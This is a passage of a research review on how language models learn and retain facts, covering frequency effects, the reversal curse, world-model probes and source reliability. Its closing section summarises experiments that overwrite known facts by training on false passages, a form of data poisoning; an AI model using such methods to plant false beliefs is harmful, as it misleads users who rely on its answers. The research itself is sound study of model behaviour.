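If facts accumulate through exposure, a model should know common facts better than rare ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, using 1,197 real facts in 12 languages. They counted the documents in OLMo's training data that mention both halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", and tested the model at many points during pretraining. By the end, the logarithm of this count correlated at 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled the fact. The model learned the common facts early. It answered about 80% of the English questions correctly after 209 billion tokens and hardly improved over the next 1.5 trillion.

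The correlation of 0.93 describes a trend over many facts, and frequency is a less reliable guide to individual ones. When Liu and colleagues used frequency alone to predict whether the model would recall each fact, with the best cut-off for each language, they were right 60% to 84% of the time. For English the best cut-off was 108 documents, and the 82% accuracy implies that the model failed on about 200 facts that were more common than that. In Catalan the model recalled 384 facts that fell below the cut-off. Liu and colleagues attribute most such successes to English text about the same facts. This transfer was limited and mostly involved relations between named entities, whose names often look alike in the two languages.

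Counting documents that contain two names is also a crude measure, because a text can refer to France as "the country" or "it". For *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) therefore labelled mentions of people, places and things throughout the English Wikipedia, including pronouns and descriptions, and trained 12 small models on it. How often a question's subject and answer appeared together predicted the models' accuracy better than how often either appeared alone or how many page views their Wikipedia articles had.

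Even with this better count, frequency left much unexplained. Gottesman and colleagues counted the facts their largest model gained and lost between successive versions. It learned 8% of the facts that had come up between one and ten times, and forgot 5.2% of those that had come up more than a thousand times. Among the most frequent facts, those it answered correctly had more often appeared with both names spelled out than those it got wrong. This is only a correlation, and nobody has yet replaced the pronouns with names to see whether the model then learns more.

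Facts that appear often in training are easier for a model to recall and harder to override in the prompt. When Gottesman and colleagues put a false version of a fact before the question, the model was less likely to repeat the falsehood if the two terms of the original fact had often appeared together in training.

The variety of the text can matter as much as the number of repeats. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, collected 36 recent research papers, court opinions and medical case reports, and rewrote each as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers. They trained OLMo 2 models on different mixtures of these texts, keeping the total number of tokens about the documents the same. In the version closest to real pretraining, they tested a 7-billion-weight model on multiple-choice questions that required combining facts.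 The model scored 41.3% before any of this training, 42.1% after training on repeats of the original documents, 41.7% after training on the originals plus paraphrases, and 50.9% after training on only the rewrites in other genres.

The rewrites also helped on questions about single facts, even though every answer was a phrase from the original document. The same model scored 42.3% on these questions, compared with 37.2% for repeats. But the model that saw only rewrites did worse than the one that saw only repeats at filling in the missing phrase at the end of a sentence. Models seem to learn a document's wording from repeats and its content from rewrites. Those with 1 billion weights gained little from the rewrites, while larger ones gained more.

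### Recognition before recall

Language models, like people, often recognise a name that they could not have produced themselves. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 150 facts they had invented, each stated in ten different wordings. One fact was that a medicine called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. After every pass through the statements, the researchers tested recall by asking what cures the disease, and recognition by asking whether Hoibalbali cures it and whether a wrong candidate does. A model that said yes to every candidate would score 50% on recognition.

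All eight models learned to recognize facts before they could recall them. For a while, they could tell true statements from false ones well above chance but almost never produced the answer. With more exposure, recall usually caught up, although in one of the smaller models it never did. The training loss fell smoothly throughout and did not show when the gap between recognition and recall opened or closed. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and settled at a higher level.

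Part of the gap between recognition and recall arises because recall questions are harder. To recognise a fact, a model only has to answer yes or no about a name already in its context, whereas to recall it, the model has to produce an unusual name token by token. The gap still matters for what a model holds, because a fact it can only recognise does not count as stored, even though the weights contain information about it.

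Commercial models have the same gap between recall and recognition on real facts that people rarely write about. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 for the scores of professional basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right score half the time, but when shown a score, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If two people disagree about a game's score and one of them is right, the model, judging each score separately, will accept only the right one in about 70% of cases (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one in about 2%. Recall and recognition were both high for share prices, which many sources record, but recall of winning lottery numbers was poor in every year. GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest version, refused most open questions about the less widely covered subjects instead of guessing, probably because OpenAI trained it to, but it did not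 hold back in the same way when asked to confirm an answer.

Because of this gap, a model can learn a new answer when a fact changes and still accept the old one. Davidson and colleagues took models that had learned one answer and trained them on the same statements with a different answer. The models then gave the new answer to open questions but still accepted the old one when asked to confirm it. The new training text contained no statement that the old answer was wrong, and real news reports often lack one too. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 made a similar mistake with the weekly music charts. When asked about a chart position in a particular week, they were worse at rejecting a song that had held that position a week earlier or later than at rejecting another song from the top ten.

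### Teaching facts to a finished model

Developers often want to add facts after pretraining, for example to update a model past its knowledge cutoff. Some facts are much easier to add than others. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give the official codes for 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Before training, they asked the model for each code 50 times, sampling tokens according to their probabilities. They counted a term as latent knowledge if any of the 50 answers was right, even if the model's most probable answer was wrong.

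The model needed an average of 2.9 passes through the training data to learn a code that was already latent, and 11.4 passes to learn one that was not. The difference remained after Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi accounted for how often the terms and codes appear in the medical literature. It fits well with the idea that models learn facts gradually, and that a latent fact is one the model has partly learned from earlier exposures. Codes are an extreme case, though, because the word "ataxia" gives no clue to its number.

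Models learn facts less reliably from ordinary prose. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) trained three models on up-to-date versions of about 9,000 Wikipedia articles and tested them after every pass with questions about 100 people and places. The loss fell steadily, but factual recall fluctuated. With one common training method, OLMo's recall peaked after the second pass and then declined, so the version with the lowest loss was not the one that recalled the most facts. Recall about frequently mentioned people and places improved briefly and then declined. The models learned very little about the rarer ones, even though each appeared in at least 1,000 documents of OLMo's original training data.

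Mousavi and colleagues trained the smallest model on the 100 main articles for 100 passes. Its recall peaked at about 38% within the first five passes and then dropped to between 20% and 23%, while its score on unrelated tests fell from 50% to below 30%. Including the relevant article in the prompt worked better than any of the training runs.

One reason for caution is that Mousavi and colleagues used LoRA and adjusted only part of the attention layers. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, the models stored facts mainly in the MLP layers, so adjusting attention may have been a poor way to add new ones. But fine-tuning also did damage in those experiments, where every weight could change. When Zucchet and colleagues trained their small models on biographies of new people, accuracy on the old people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones.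 The attention patterns stayed stable, which suggests that new associations overwrote old ones in the MLP layers. Mixing old biographies into the new data reduced the damage but did not prevent the initial fall.

### Facts that survive out of reach

A model that stops answering questions about a fact may not have lost it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a small Qwen3 model twenty invented facts one after another, starting each time from the weights left by the previous fact. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. In one version, the model repeatedly saw each fact as the same statement in two formats. In the other, it saw 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and a practical consequence of the fact.

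After teaching the model the last of twenty facts, O'Neill and colleagues tested it on the previous nineteen with questions it had never seen. It answered 1% of the questions correctly when it had learned from repeated statements and 46% when it had learned from varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%. Immediately after learning a fact from repeated statements, the model could often recite it but not apply it, so variety helped the model use facts as well as retain them.

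A possible explanation is that varied examples store a fact more securely. O'Neill and colleagues tested this by teaching a model one fact and then ten others. They varied the teaching method for the first fact and for the later ones independently. The table gives the percentage of questions about the first fact that the model still answered correctly.

| Method for the first fact | Later facts as repeated statements | Later facts as varied examples |
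|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

In this experiment, the method used to teach the first fact made no clear difference to whether the model could still use it after later training, while the method used to teach the later facts made a very large difference. Drilling one sentence moved the weights further than the same number of steps on varied text, which may explain part of this result, since O'Neill and colleagues did not equalise the size of the changes.

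They then looked at the 54 cases, across three runs, in which the model had trained on repeated statements of a fact but failed every question about it. For each, they checked how probable the model still found a plain statement of the fact, on a scale where 0 is the value before it learned the fact and 1 is the value just afterwards. This is essentially the retainability that Chang and colleagues measured in their pretraining experiments. The median was 0.69, so in the median case the model had kept more than two thirds of what it gained on this measure, yet could not answer any of the questions. Chang and colleagues did not test what their models would write, so their curves may overstate how much usable knowledge survives.

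In about two thirds of the wrong answers to these questions, the model brought in material from a fact it had learned later. When asked about Zorvathine, for example, it might describe an invented substance that came after. So the newer facts seem to have interfered with recall of the older ones without erasing them. The evidence for this is indirect, because a raised probability for one sentence doesn't prove that anyone could get the model to use the fact again. Some of the failures may also reflect general damage, since even with varied examples, the model's average score on unrelated tasks fell from 81% to 62% over the twenty facts. Still, if a model stops giving an old answer after being trained on a correction, its developer cannot conclude that the old fact has left the weights.

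## When a learned fact extends to its consequences

Someone who learns that Canberra is the capital of Australia can also say which country has Canberra as its capital. A language model that has learned a new fact in training often can't answer the same kind of reversed question. But models have also worked out facts that no training document stated. How far a fact extends depends partly on how it is worded in the training text and partly on how the model already represents the people, places or things involved.

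### Facts tied to a sentence

A model can memorise a text without being able to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with biographies of 100,000 imaginary people. Each six-sentence biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, in that order. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models on all the biographies from scratch, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They tested the models with the same questions about the other half, whose biographies had also been in the training data.

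When the training text contained one biography per person, the models could reproduce it almost perfectly but correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half. Neither a larger model nor more than a thousand passes through the text solved the problem. Training on five differently worded biographies per person raised the figure to 41%, and also varying the sentence order raised it to 96.6%.

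To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each attribute from the model's activations at various points in a biography. When the model had trained on single biographies, the classifiers could barely predict a person's employer until the word just before the employer's name. The model seemed to have learned that someone born on 2 October 1996 who went to MIT works at Meta, rather than that Anya works at Meta. A question that contains only Anya's name doesn't supply those earlier facts, so the model can't recall her employer. When the model had trained on varied biographies, the classifiers could predict all six attributes almost perfectly as soon as the name had appeared. In the single biographies, the birth date came straight after the name, and the models got 33% of the birth dates right.

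Giving several biographies to only some of the people also improved answers about those who had just one. Mixing the questions about the first half into the biographies from the start of training raised accuracy on the second half to 86.6%, even with one biography each. Pretraining text describes Abraham Lincoln in thousands of different ways, so a chatbot probably has few such problems with him. The risk is greater for a fact that appears in only one form in the training text, such as a rule in a company handbook. O'Neill and colleagues found that varied examples also help models retain facts through later training.

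### The reversal curse

Rewording a fact may not be enough if every version mentions its two halves in the same order. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about celebrities, each in 30 paraphrases. For 30 of the facts the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30 the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The training text also contained 30 facts in both orders, so the model could learn that such facts can be reversed. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model on new questions.

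| Order in the training text | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a whole description is harder to match exactly than a name. In the reverse direction, the researchers found no sign of learning. After the description of Barrington's film, the model gave her name no more probability than it gave a random name from the same data. The results were the same for models with 350 million to 175 billion weights.

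The way models learn to predict the next token explains much of this. If a sentence consists of a name A followed by a description B, its loss is

loss = −ln P(A) − ln P(B | A)

where P(B | A) is the probability of the description after the name. A question that gives the description and asks for the name depends on P(A | B), which does not appear in the loss. The two are related by Bayes' rule:

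P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B)

Suppose 30 names are equally likely, and the description has a probability of 0.5 after the right name and 0.001 after each of the others. The right name should then have a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 29 × 0.001), or about 95%, after the description. But no part of a transformer has to carry out this calculation. Training has changed what the model looks up when it reads "Daphne Barrington", but nothing in training has required a change in what it looks up when it reads the title of her film. Berglund and colleagues call the gradient update "myopic" for this reason, though they offer the explanation only as a sketch.

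Later experiments that changed what the model has to predict support it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama, an ordinary next-token predictor, with GLM, which learns by filling in blanks in a text. On one reversal task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, and the models became much better at reversals. But reading in both directions isn't enough. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave their set of biographies to BERT-style models, which see the text on both sides of a gap, the models could answer questions only if the answer was a single word or a few independent words.

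Real facts show a similar imbalance. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities and got a correct parent 79% of the time. When they gave it the parent and asked for the child, it was correct 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name her son. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented celebrities, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on, and OpenAI may have trained it not to identify private individuals. But Llama models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child. More text may not solve the problem. Golovneva and colleagues point out that most names are rare even in trillions of tokens, so many facts will appear in only one order.

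Models that show the reversal curse can still reverse a fact easily when the sentence is in their context. They have the logical ability but don't apply it to the text they are training on. The reversal curse is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a model works like a database, with each fact filed under whichever name came first.

### Learning from context and from training

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two ways of learning directly by giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts either in its context or through fine-tuning. In their first test, which used the invented celebrities, the model identified people from their descriptions almost perfectly when the whole training set was in its context. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was close to zero, worse than guessing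 among the four names offered, because it had learned to favor certain names after any description.

Context probably has the advantage over training because the question comes after the facts, so attention can pick out the relevant sentence and use it in whichever direction the question requires. A gradient step has to change the weights before anyone has asked the question.

Real knowledge is more connected than a list of celebrities, so Lampinen and colleagues also built a dataset about 110 categories of animals and objects, with made-up words in place of the real ones. One article might say that gruds are abmes and another that abmes are rony, from which it follows that gruds are rony. Context still worked better than fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin. The fine-tuned model now got some reversals right, possibly because other sentences gave it a second way to connect the terms. For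 example, a model that has read "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" has two reasons to associate eagles with birds. When the only fact given about a category was which larger category it belonged to, the model struggled to infer its other properties, and context helped very little.

The most effective fix was to work out the consequences of the facts before training. Lampinen and colleagues gave a language model the facts in context, had it write rewordings, reversals and further consequences, and then fine-tuned on the enlarged set. This often worked better than putting the original facts in context. The consequences were already implicit in the original text, but writing them out turns each one into a sentence that the model must learn to predict.

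Lampinen and colleagues tested only Gemini 1.5 Flash, an old model, and no models that reason at length before answering. A reasoning model might recall a fact, write it down and then reverse it in its own context, but it would first need a cue that leads it to recall the fact. For example, given the name of Tom Cruise's mother, it could not identify her son this way unless her name led it to recall Tom Cruise.

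### Facts that no document states

In other experiments, models learn things from training that are not stated in the documents. Researchers call it "out-of-context reasoning" when a model uses information from its training that is absent from the prompt. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could piece together a fact from thousands of indirect hints.

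The researchers chose five cities, Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and gave each a code name such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 examples, about 5,000 per city, that gave the distance or compass direction between a coded city and a known one. In one example, the distance between City 50337 and Sydney was 16,900 km. They used only known cities at least 2,000 km from the coded city, so that the model could not just pick a close neighbour. They also added random errors to the distances to keep them from matching figures the model had memorised. The examples gave no other information about the coded city, including its name or country.

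After the model had trained on the examples once, the researchers asked it "What is City 50337?" The distances were not in its context and it could not write out its reasoning, but it named the right city 56% of the time on average across ten fine-tuned models. It could also use the city's identity to choose a common food there. With foods from neighbouring countries as the alternatives, it gave the right one a probability of 57%.

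Two differences help explain the contrast with the reversal curse. If the model learns to treat City 50337 as Paris, it can use what it already knows about where Paris is to improve its predictions on thousands of training examples at once, so training reinforces the inference. In the celebrity experiment, being able to get from the film to Daphne Barrington would not have improved the prediction of any training sentence. The questions about City 50337 also start from the code name, as the training examples did, so the model does not have to reverse anything.

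In another task, the models saw only the inputs and outputs of simple arithmetic functions. Afterwards, they could often write a definition of the function, and they could work out an input from an output even though training had always shown the input first. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models already knew how to invert such functions. The models did poorly on harder tasks, and in one they could barely identify which two functions had produced the data.

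GPT-3.5 did worse on all five of Treutlein and colleagues' tasks when it had the examples in context than when it was trained on them. The results for Gemini seem to point the other way, but they come from very different tasks. Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemini explicit statements from which it could reach the answer in one or two steps. Treutlein and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 noisy measurements, with at most 200 in context, and did not let it write out any reasoning. Context seems to work better when a model has to apply a few clear statements, and training when it has to learn a pattern spread over thousands of examples.

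Models can also draw conclusions about themselves from training. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two earlier findings of this kind. A model trained on examples of insecure code can report that it writes insecure code, and a model trained to give nineteenth-century bird names behaves more generally as if it lived in the nineteenth century. The second inference goes too far, since there are many reasons to use an old bird name.

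Accurate facts can also spread too far. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) trained models on true descriptions of risky behaviour, such as animals jumping from high cliffs, and then asked them about physical safety. The models applied what is normal for the animals to situations where it would be dangerous. Applying a fact more widely therefore does not always mean that a model understands it better, since good understanding should include recognising where the fact stops applying.

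### Maps in the activations

If a model has a connected picture of some subject, researchers might be able to find it in the model's activations. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of almost 40,000 places through Llama 2 and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They then fitted a linear probe, which predicts a place's latitude and longitude as weighted sums of those activations, and tested it on places left out of the fitting. For the largest Llama 2 model, the predictions had an R² of 0.91, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. For places within New York City, R² was only 0.36. Similar probes could predict the dates of historical figures, books and news headlines.

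Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the model might hold only which country each place is in, with the probe supplying the geography. They fitted probes without any places from a particular country, then tested them on that country. They scored each prediction by the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to the true location. Leaving out the country raised this error from 7% to 16%, where chance would be 50%. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not in exactly the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark treat this as weak evidence that the model represents space itself, since it might instead hold a hierarchy of regions that don't follow national borders.

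Earlier researchers had found something similar with a transformer trained only on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8 by 8 board. They could read the state of the board from the model's activations. Results like these are evidence that predicting text can teach a model more than which words go together. But a probe can find information that the model never uses, and a model that has learned where cities are may still be wrong about the roads between them.

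### Whether the maps are coherent

Good predictions are a poor test of whether a model has such a map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board is 1,000 rows high, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board.

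They then trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, which they built from the start and end points of real taxi rides. The models almost always predicted a legal turn, and a probe could read the current intersection from their activations more than 90% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes had learned the map by the usual standards, since it also found the true shortest route for 97% of new journeys.

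Vafa and colleagues added a test based on the principle that if two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be open to both. The model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1, and another trained on random routes scored 0.50. The street map the researchers reconstructed from the second model's directions contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets.

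This incoherence caused errors when the researchers forced detours by replacing some of the models' turns with random legal ones. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid journeys from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 8%. The model trained on random routes still completed 97% of its journeys when half the turns were detours. In Othello, too, a model trained on artificial games passed the tests of coherence, while one trained on championship games failed them. As with the biographies, variety in the training text mattered, in this case because a model trained only on sensible routes learns little about the streets those routes avoid.

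Larger, general-purpose models had the same weakness. GPT-4 solved all of the researchers' puzzles about seating three people in three chairs, but scored only 0.21 on the test of whether it treated equivalent sets of clues alike. Newer models may do better, but the result shows that a model can get every final answer right without keeping track of the situation consistently.

A second test is to see which new tasks a model learns easily. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer that predicted the orbits of planets very accurately. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples to output the force on each planet. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should have learned this easily, but the forces it predicted followed a nonsensical law, which was different for each sample of solar systems. Similarly, when the researchers fine-tuned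 Othello models on new tasks, the models tended to treat two positions as alike if the same moves were legal in both, even when the discs were in different places.

Part of the failure with planets came from the way the researchers presented the data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that the orbit model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so at the start of training it had no information about which positions were close together. They gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Given a long history of positions, it learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they restricted its attention to the last few positions, it learned to represent Newton's forces.

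A transformer can therefore learn the underlying laws if its design makes them the easiest way to predict. But chatbots work with tokens and very long contexts, and the planet models did not learn the laws under those conditions. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) also warns that probes can make a model's representation of a game look sounder than it is, and cites evidence that the Othello model's representation of the board is fragmented. These results suggest that models often learn real structure but only in patches, and that where the training data was dense enough, a model can give excellent answers that hide the gaps.

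### Which facts support new learning

Researchers can also ask which of a model's facts help it learn something new. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) studied this by building new facts on ones the model already knew. For example, the researchers might assign each continent a random animal, with the crab for Europe and the zebra for Asia. They then fine-tuned the model on sentences from an imaginary novel in which the emblem of Paris is the crab and the emblem of Tokyo is the zebra, without mentioning continents. Finally, they tested whether the model would give the crab to Munich, which had not appeared in the fine-tuning.

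Mehri and Schütze did this with 70 relations, such as companies and their headquarters, and 11 open models with 2 billion to 27 billion weights. Before any fine-tuning, they measured for each relation how often the model picked the right continent for a place (recall) and how well a linear probe could read the continent from the activations at the place's name. Every model learned its training examples perfectly, so any differences in the results came from how far the new facts extended.

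The probe's accuracy beforehand strongly predicted success afterwards. Within each model, the correlation across relations was between 0.87 and 0.92. It was still between 0.70 and 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze controlled for recall, the number of possible answers, the number of training examples and how often the places or companies appear in pretraining text. Recall was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74, which fell to between 0.40 and 0.58 once they controlled for the probe's accuracy. So a model could recall two kinds of fact equally well but build on only one. Mehri and Schütze call facts "active" if they support new learning and "inert" if the model can only recall them.

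The models' mistakes fitted the same explanation. If a fine-tuned model gave Munich the zebra, it had in effect placed Munich in Asia. The researchers converted each wrong answer into the fact it implied and checked whether that fact was among the three answers the probe had ranked highest for the same subject. It was for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% when they shuffled the wrong answers among subjects. For the three answers the original model itself had ranked highest, the figures were 11.5% and 7.3%. So fine-tuning seems to build on the information a linear probe can read, even where the model's own answers would have been more accurate.

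This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments, where models answered questions about a person only if the activations at the person's name already contained the answer. The newer evidence comes from real knowledge in ordinary pretrained models, but it is correlational. Nobody has yet made an inert relation linearly readable and checked whether new facts then spread along it. The emblem tests also involve a loose kind of generalisation, in which similar things probably share a label. A relation that passes them might still fail at strict deductions or reversals.

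## How training settles conflicting and unreliable claims

Training text contains conflicting answers to many questions. It includes errors, fiction, lies and outdated reports. Which answer a model gives depends heavily on how often each one appears, and also on the kind of text each appears in and whether the wrong answers agree with one another.

### When a common association beats a rarer fact

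A model can give a wrong answer even if no training document states it. *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Kang and Choi, 2023) studied GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. Kang and Choi counted the documents in the Pile that mention both halves of a fact, then had the model complete sentences such as "Tim Mitchell was born in". The right answer is Detroit, which appears with his name in 19 documents, but GPT-J answered London, which appears with his name in 246.

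Suppose a model's scores for the two cities depended only on those counts. The odds on London would be 246 to 19, or about 13 to 1, and London's score would be higher by ln(246/19), or 2.56. Sentences that give Mitchell's birthplace would have to make up that difference. If each reading of such a sentence adds 0.2 to Detroit's score, as in the earlier example about rare facts, the model needs 13 readings, all recent enough that their effect hasn't faded. At most 19 documents can contain such a sentence, while the 246 that mention London needn't be about his birth.

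Associations like this are often helpful, which is why training strengthens them. When Kang and Choi limited the choice to answers of the right type, a program that always picked the answer that appeared most often with the subject got about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J did. But these associations also lead to errors. In 38% of GPT-J's mistakes, the wrong answer appeared with the subject more often than the right one. The figure was 95% for facts whose subject and answer hardly ever appeared together. This is partly because almost any wrong answer will appear with the subject more often than a right answer that hardly ever does. But the wrong answers in this group had an average probability of 0.26 given the subject, compared with 0.01 for the right answers, so GPT-J's errors weren't random.

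Fine-tuning did not remove the problem. Models had trouble learning facts that were rare in the Pile even when the fine-tuning data stated them. Removing the most common pairs from that data helped GPT-J memorise the rare facts that remained, but did not help it recall other rare facts.

Later research supports a weaker version of the frequency account. In *Popular but Wrong* (2025), 20% to 40% of models' wrong answers appear with the subject more often than the right answer does, so most errors must have some other cause. Between 40% and 70% of the wrong answers are more popular overall than the right one, but a wrong answer picked at random might be more popular about half the time. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) finds a more regular pattern: the error rate rises linearly with the logarithm of the ratio of the dominant fact's frequency to its rival's. Going from 2:1 to 4:1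 therefore adds as many errors as going from 50:1 to 100:1. Larger models made more of these errors.

*Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (2024) provides the best counter-evidence. It tested models on the official codes for biological concepts and found that Pythia-12B, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 were biased towards concepts that are common on the web, but GPT-4 was not. The models' accuracy still rose with how often a code and its name appear together online. A strong model may therefore stop defaulting to common answers without knowing the rare ones.

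Frequency can also outweigh a clue in the prompt. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) treats frequencies in the training text as a prior, the probabilities a model starts from before it considers the prompt. If one candidate is common enough, the model may choose it even when the prompt points to another. For example, it might answer a question about Paris, Texas, with a fact about the French capital.

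When a model settles on one of two conflicting claims, the other may stay in its weights. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, looked for where four models hold contradictory information about the same subject. The conflicts often arose and were settled in the final layers, and the results suggest that separate circuits may store the competing claims. Separate storage would help explain why the models that Davidson and colleagues retrained gave a new answer but still accepted the old one. The evidence is weaker for real subjects than for invented ones, because the researchers' interventions worked much less well on real subjects.

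### Cues to reliability

The update rule does not account for where a passage came from, but the passage often contains signs of its origin, such as its style. These signs affect the activations and therefore the gradient step.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether such signs matter. They invented 1,000 people and wrote two contradictory biographies of each, for instance one in the style of a newspaper and one in the style of a novel. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 on five versions of each biography and measured which set of facts the model rated as more probable. It rated the newspaper version higher than the novel 63.9% of the time and higher than social media posts 60.7% of the time. It rated correctly spelled text higher than poorly spelled text 59.5% of the time. The newspaper's advantage over the novel remained when the test sentences were also in the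 style of a novel, so the model was not just matching styles.

Li and colleagues suspected that models favour a style if text in that style usually agrees with the rest of the training data. To test this, they attributed biographies to made-up newspapers and added other biographies that supported one group of newspapers more often than the other. For people with no supporting biographies, the model then favoured the facts from the group that had more support elsewhere. When the two groups had equal support, it had almost no preference. The researchers also reversed the original preference for newspaper style over novels by making the novels agree with nine tenths of the supporting text. The model had learned which sources agree with most other text, and this is a reliable guide to truth only when most of that text is correct.

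*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tests whether such a cue changes what a model learns from later text. The researchers gave famous people random strings as aliases and fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, in two stages.

In the first stage, the model was trained on definitions of aliases and, in separate documents, questions and answers about them. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were random strings like the aliases. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers. If xyz was defined as Cleopatra, for example, the answers described xyz as a queen. Definitions with the unreliable tag never matched, so abc might be defined as Socrates but live in the UK according to the answers. The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases,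 some with each tag. The researchers then asked the model about these new aliases.

The model answered more of these questions correctly when the definition had carried the reliable tag. The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. The model had predicted both kinds of definition equally well during training, so the difference was in how well it could use them elsewhere. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a possible reason in the gradients. After the first stage, a training step on a definition with the reliable tag moved the weights in a direction closer to the one that would improve answers to related questions. They don't know what produces this alignment. A linear probe could not identify which tag had introduced an alias from the model's activations during a question, so the model was probably not looking up the source when it answered.

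This is evidence that training can teach a model to learn more from some sources than from others, but weaker evidence that models judge sources well. When the tags were right 95% of the time instead of always, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag, even though the questions and answers showed which definitions were true. On one direct test, which asked for the person's name, a tag the model had never seen worked better than the reliable one. The first stage may therefore have taught the model to discount the unreliable tag more than to favour the reliable one, but the researchers have no firm explanation. The unreliable definitions also had some influence in the first stage, and even documents labelled as false can shift what a model believes.

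The model treated the tag as a sign of reliability because it helped predict other training text. If the training text were full of medical myths, the model would treat a source that repeated them as reliable too. The experiments also used artificial data, so it is uncertain how much such cues matter in ordinary pretraining.

### Training on false text

In *Layer of Truth* (2025), Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka tried to replace facts that models had already learned. They continued the pretraining of four Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights, on passages about 52 well-known facts. In the false passages, for example, hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck, or the capital of France was Marseille. The passages imitated encyclopaedias, news, academic writing, forums and social media.

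| Share of false passages | How often the models gave the false answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 21% to 28% |
| 50% | over 60% for most models |
| 90% or 100% | 79% to 91% |

Larger models were not consistently better at resisting false claims. The model with 3 billion weights resisted best, while the largest did worst when nearly all the passages were false. Ambiguous answers became rarer as the share of false text rose, falling from 35% to 15% in the 3-billion model, so the models were adopting the false answers rather than becoming confused.

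The result at 10% is surprising because a model that followed the majority would have kept the true answers. However, every mixture the researchers tested included false passages, so the models might have made some of these mistakes anyway. The wording of the question also mattered. A model trained on 10% false text gave the false answer when asked to complete a sentence about the hockey puck, but it gave that answer to a direct question only when all the text was false. At the lower ratios, the models seem to have held two competing answers rather than one new belief.

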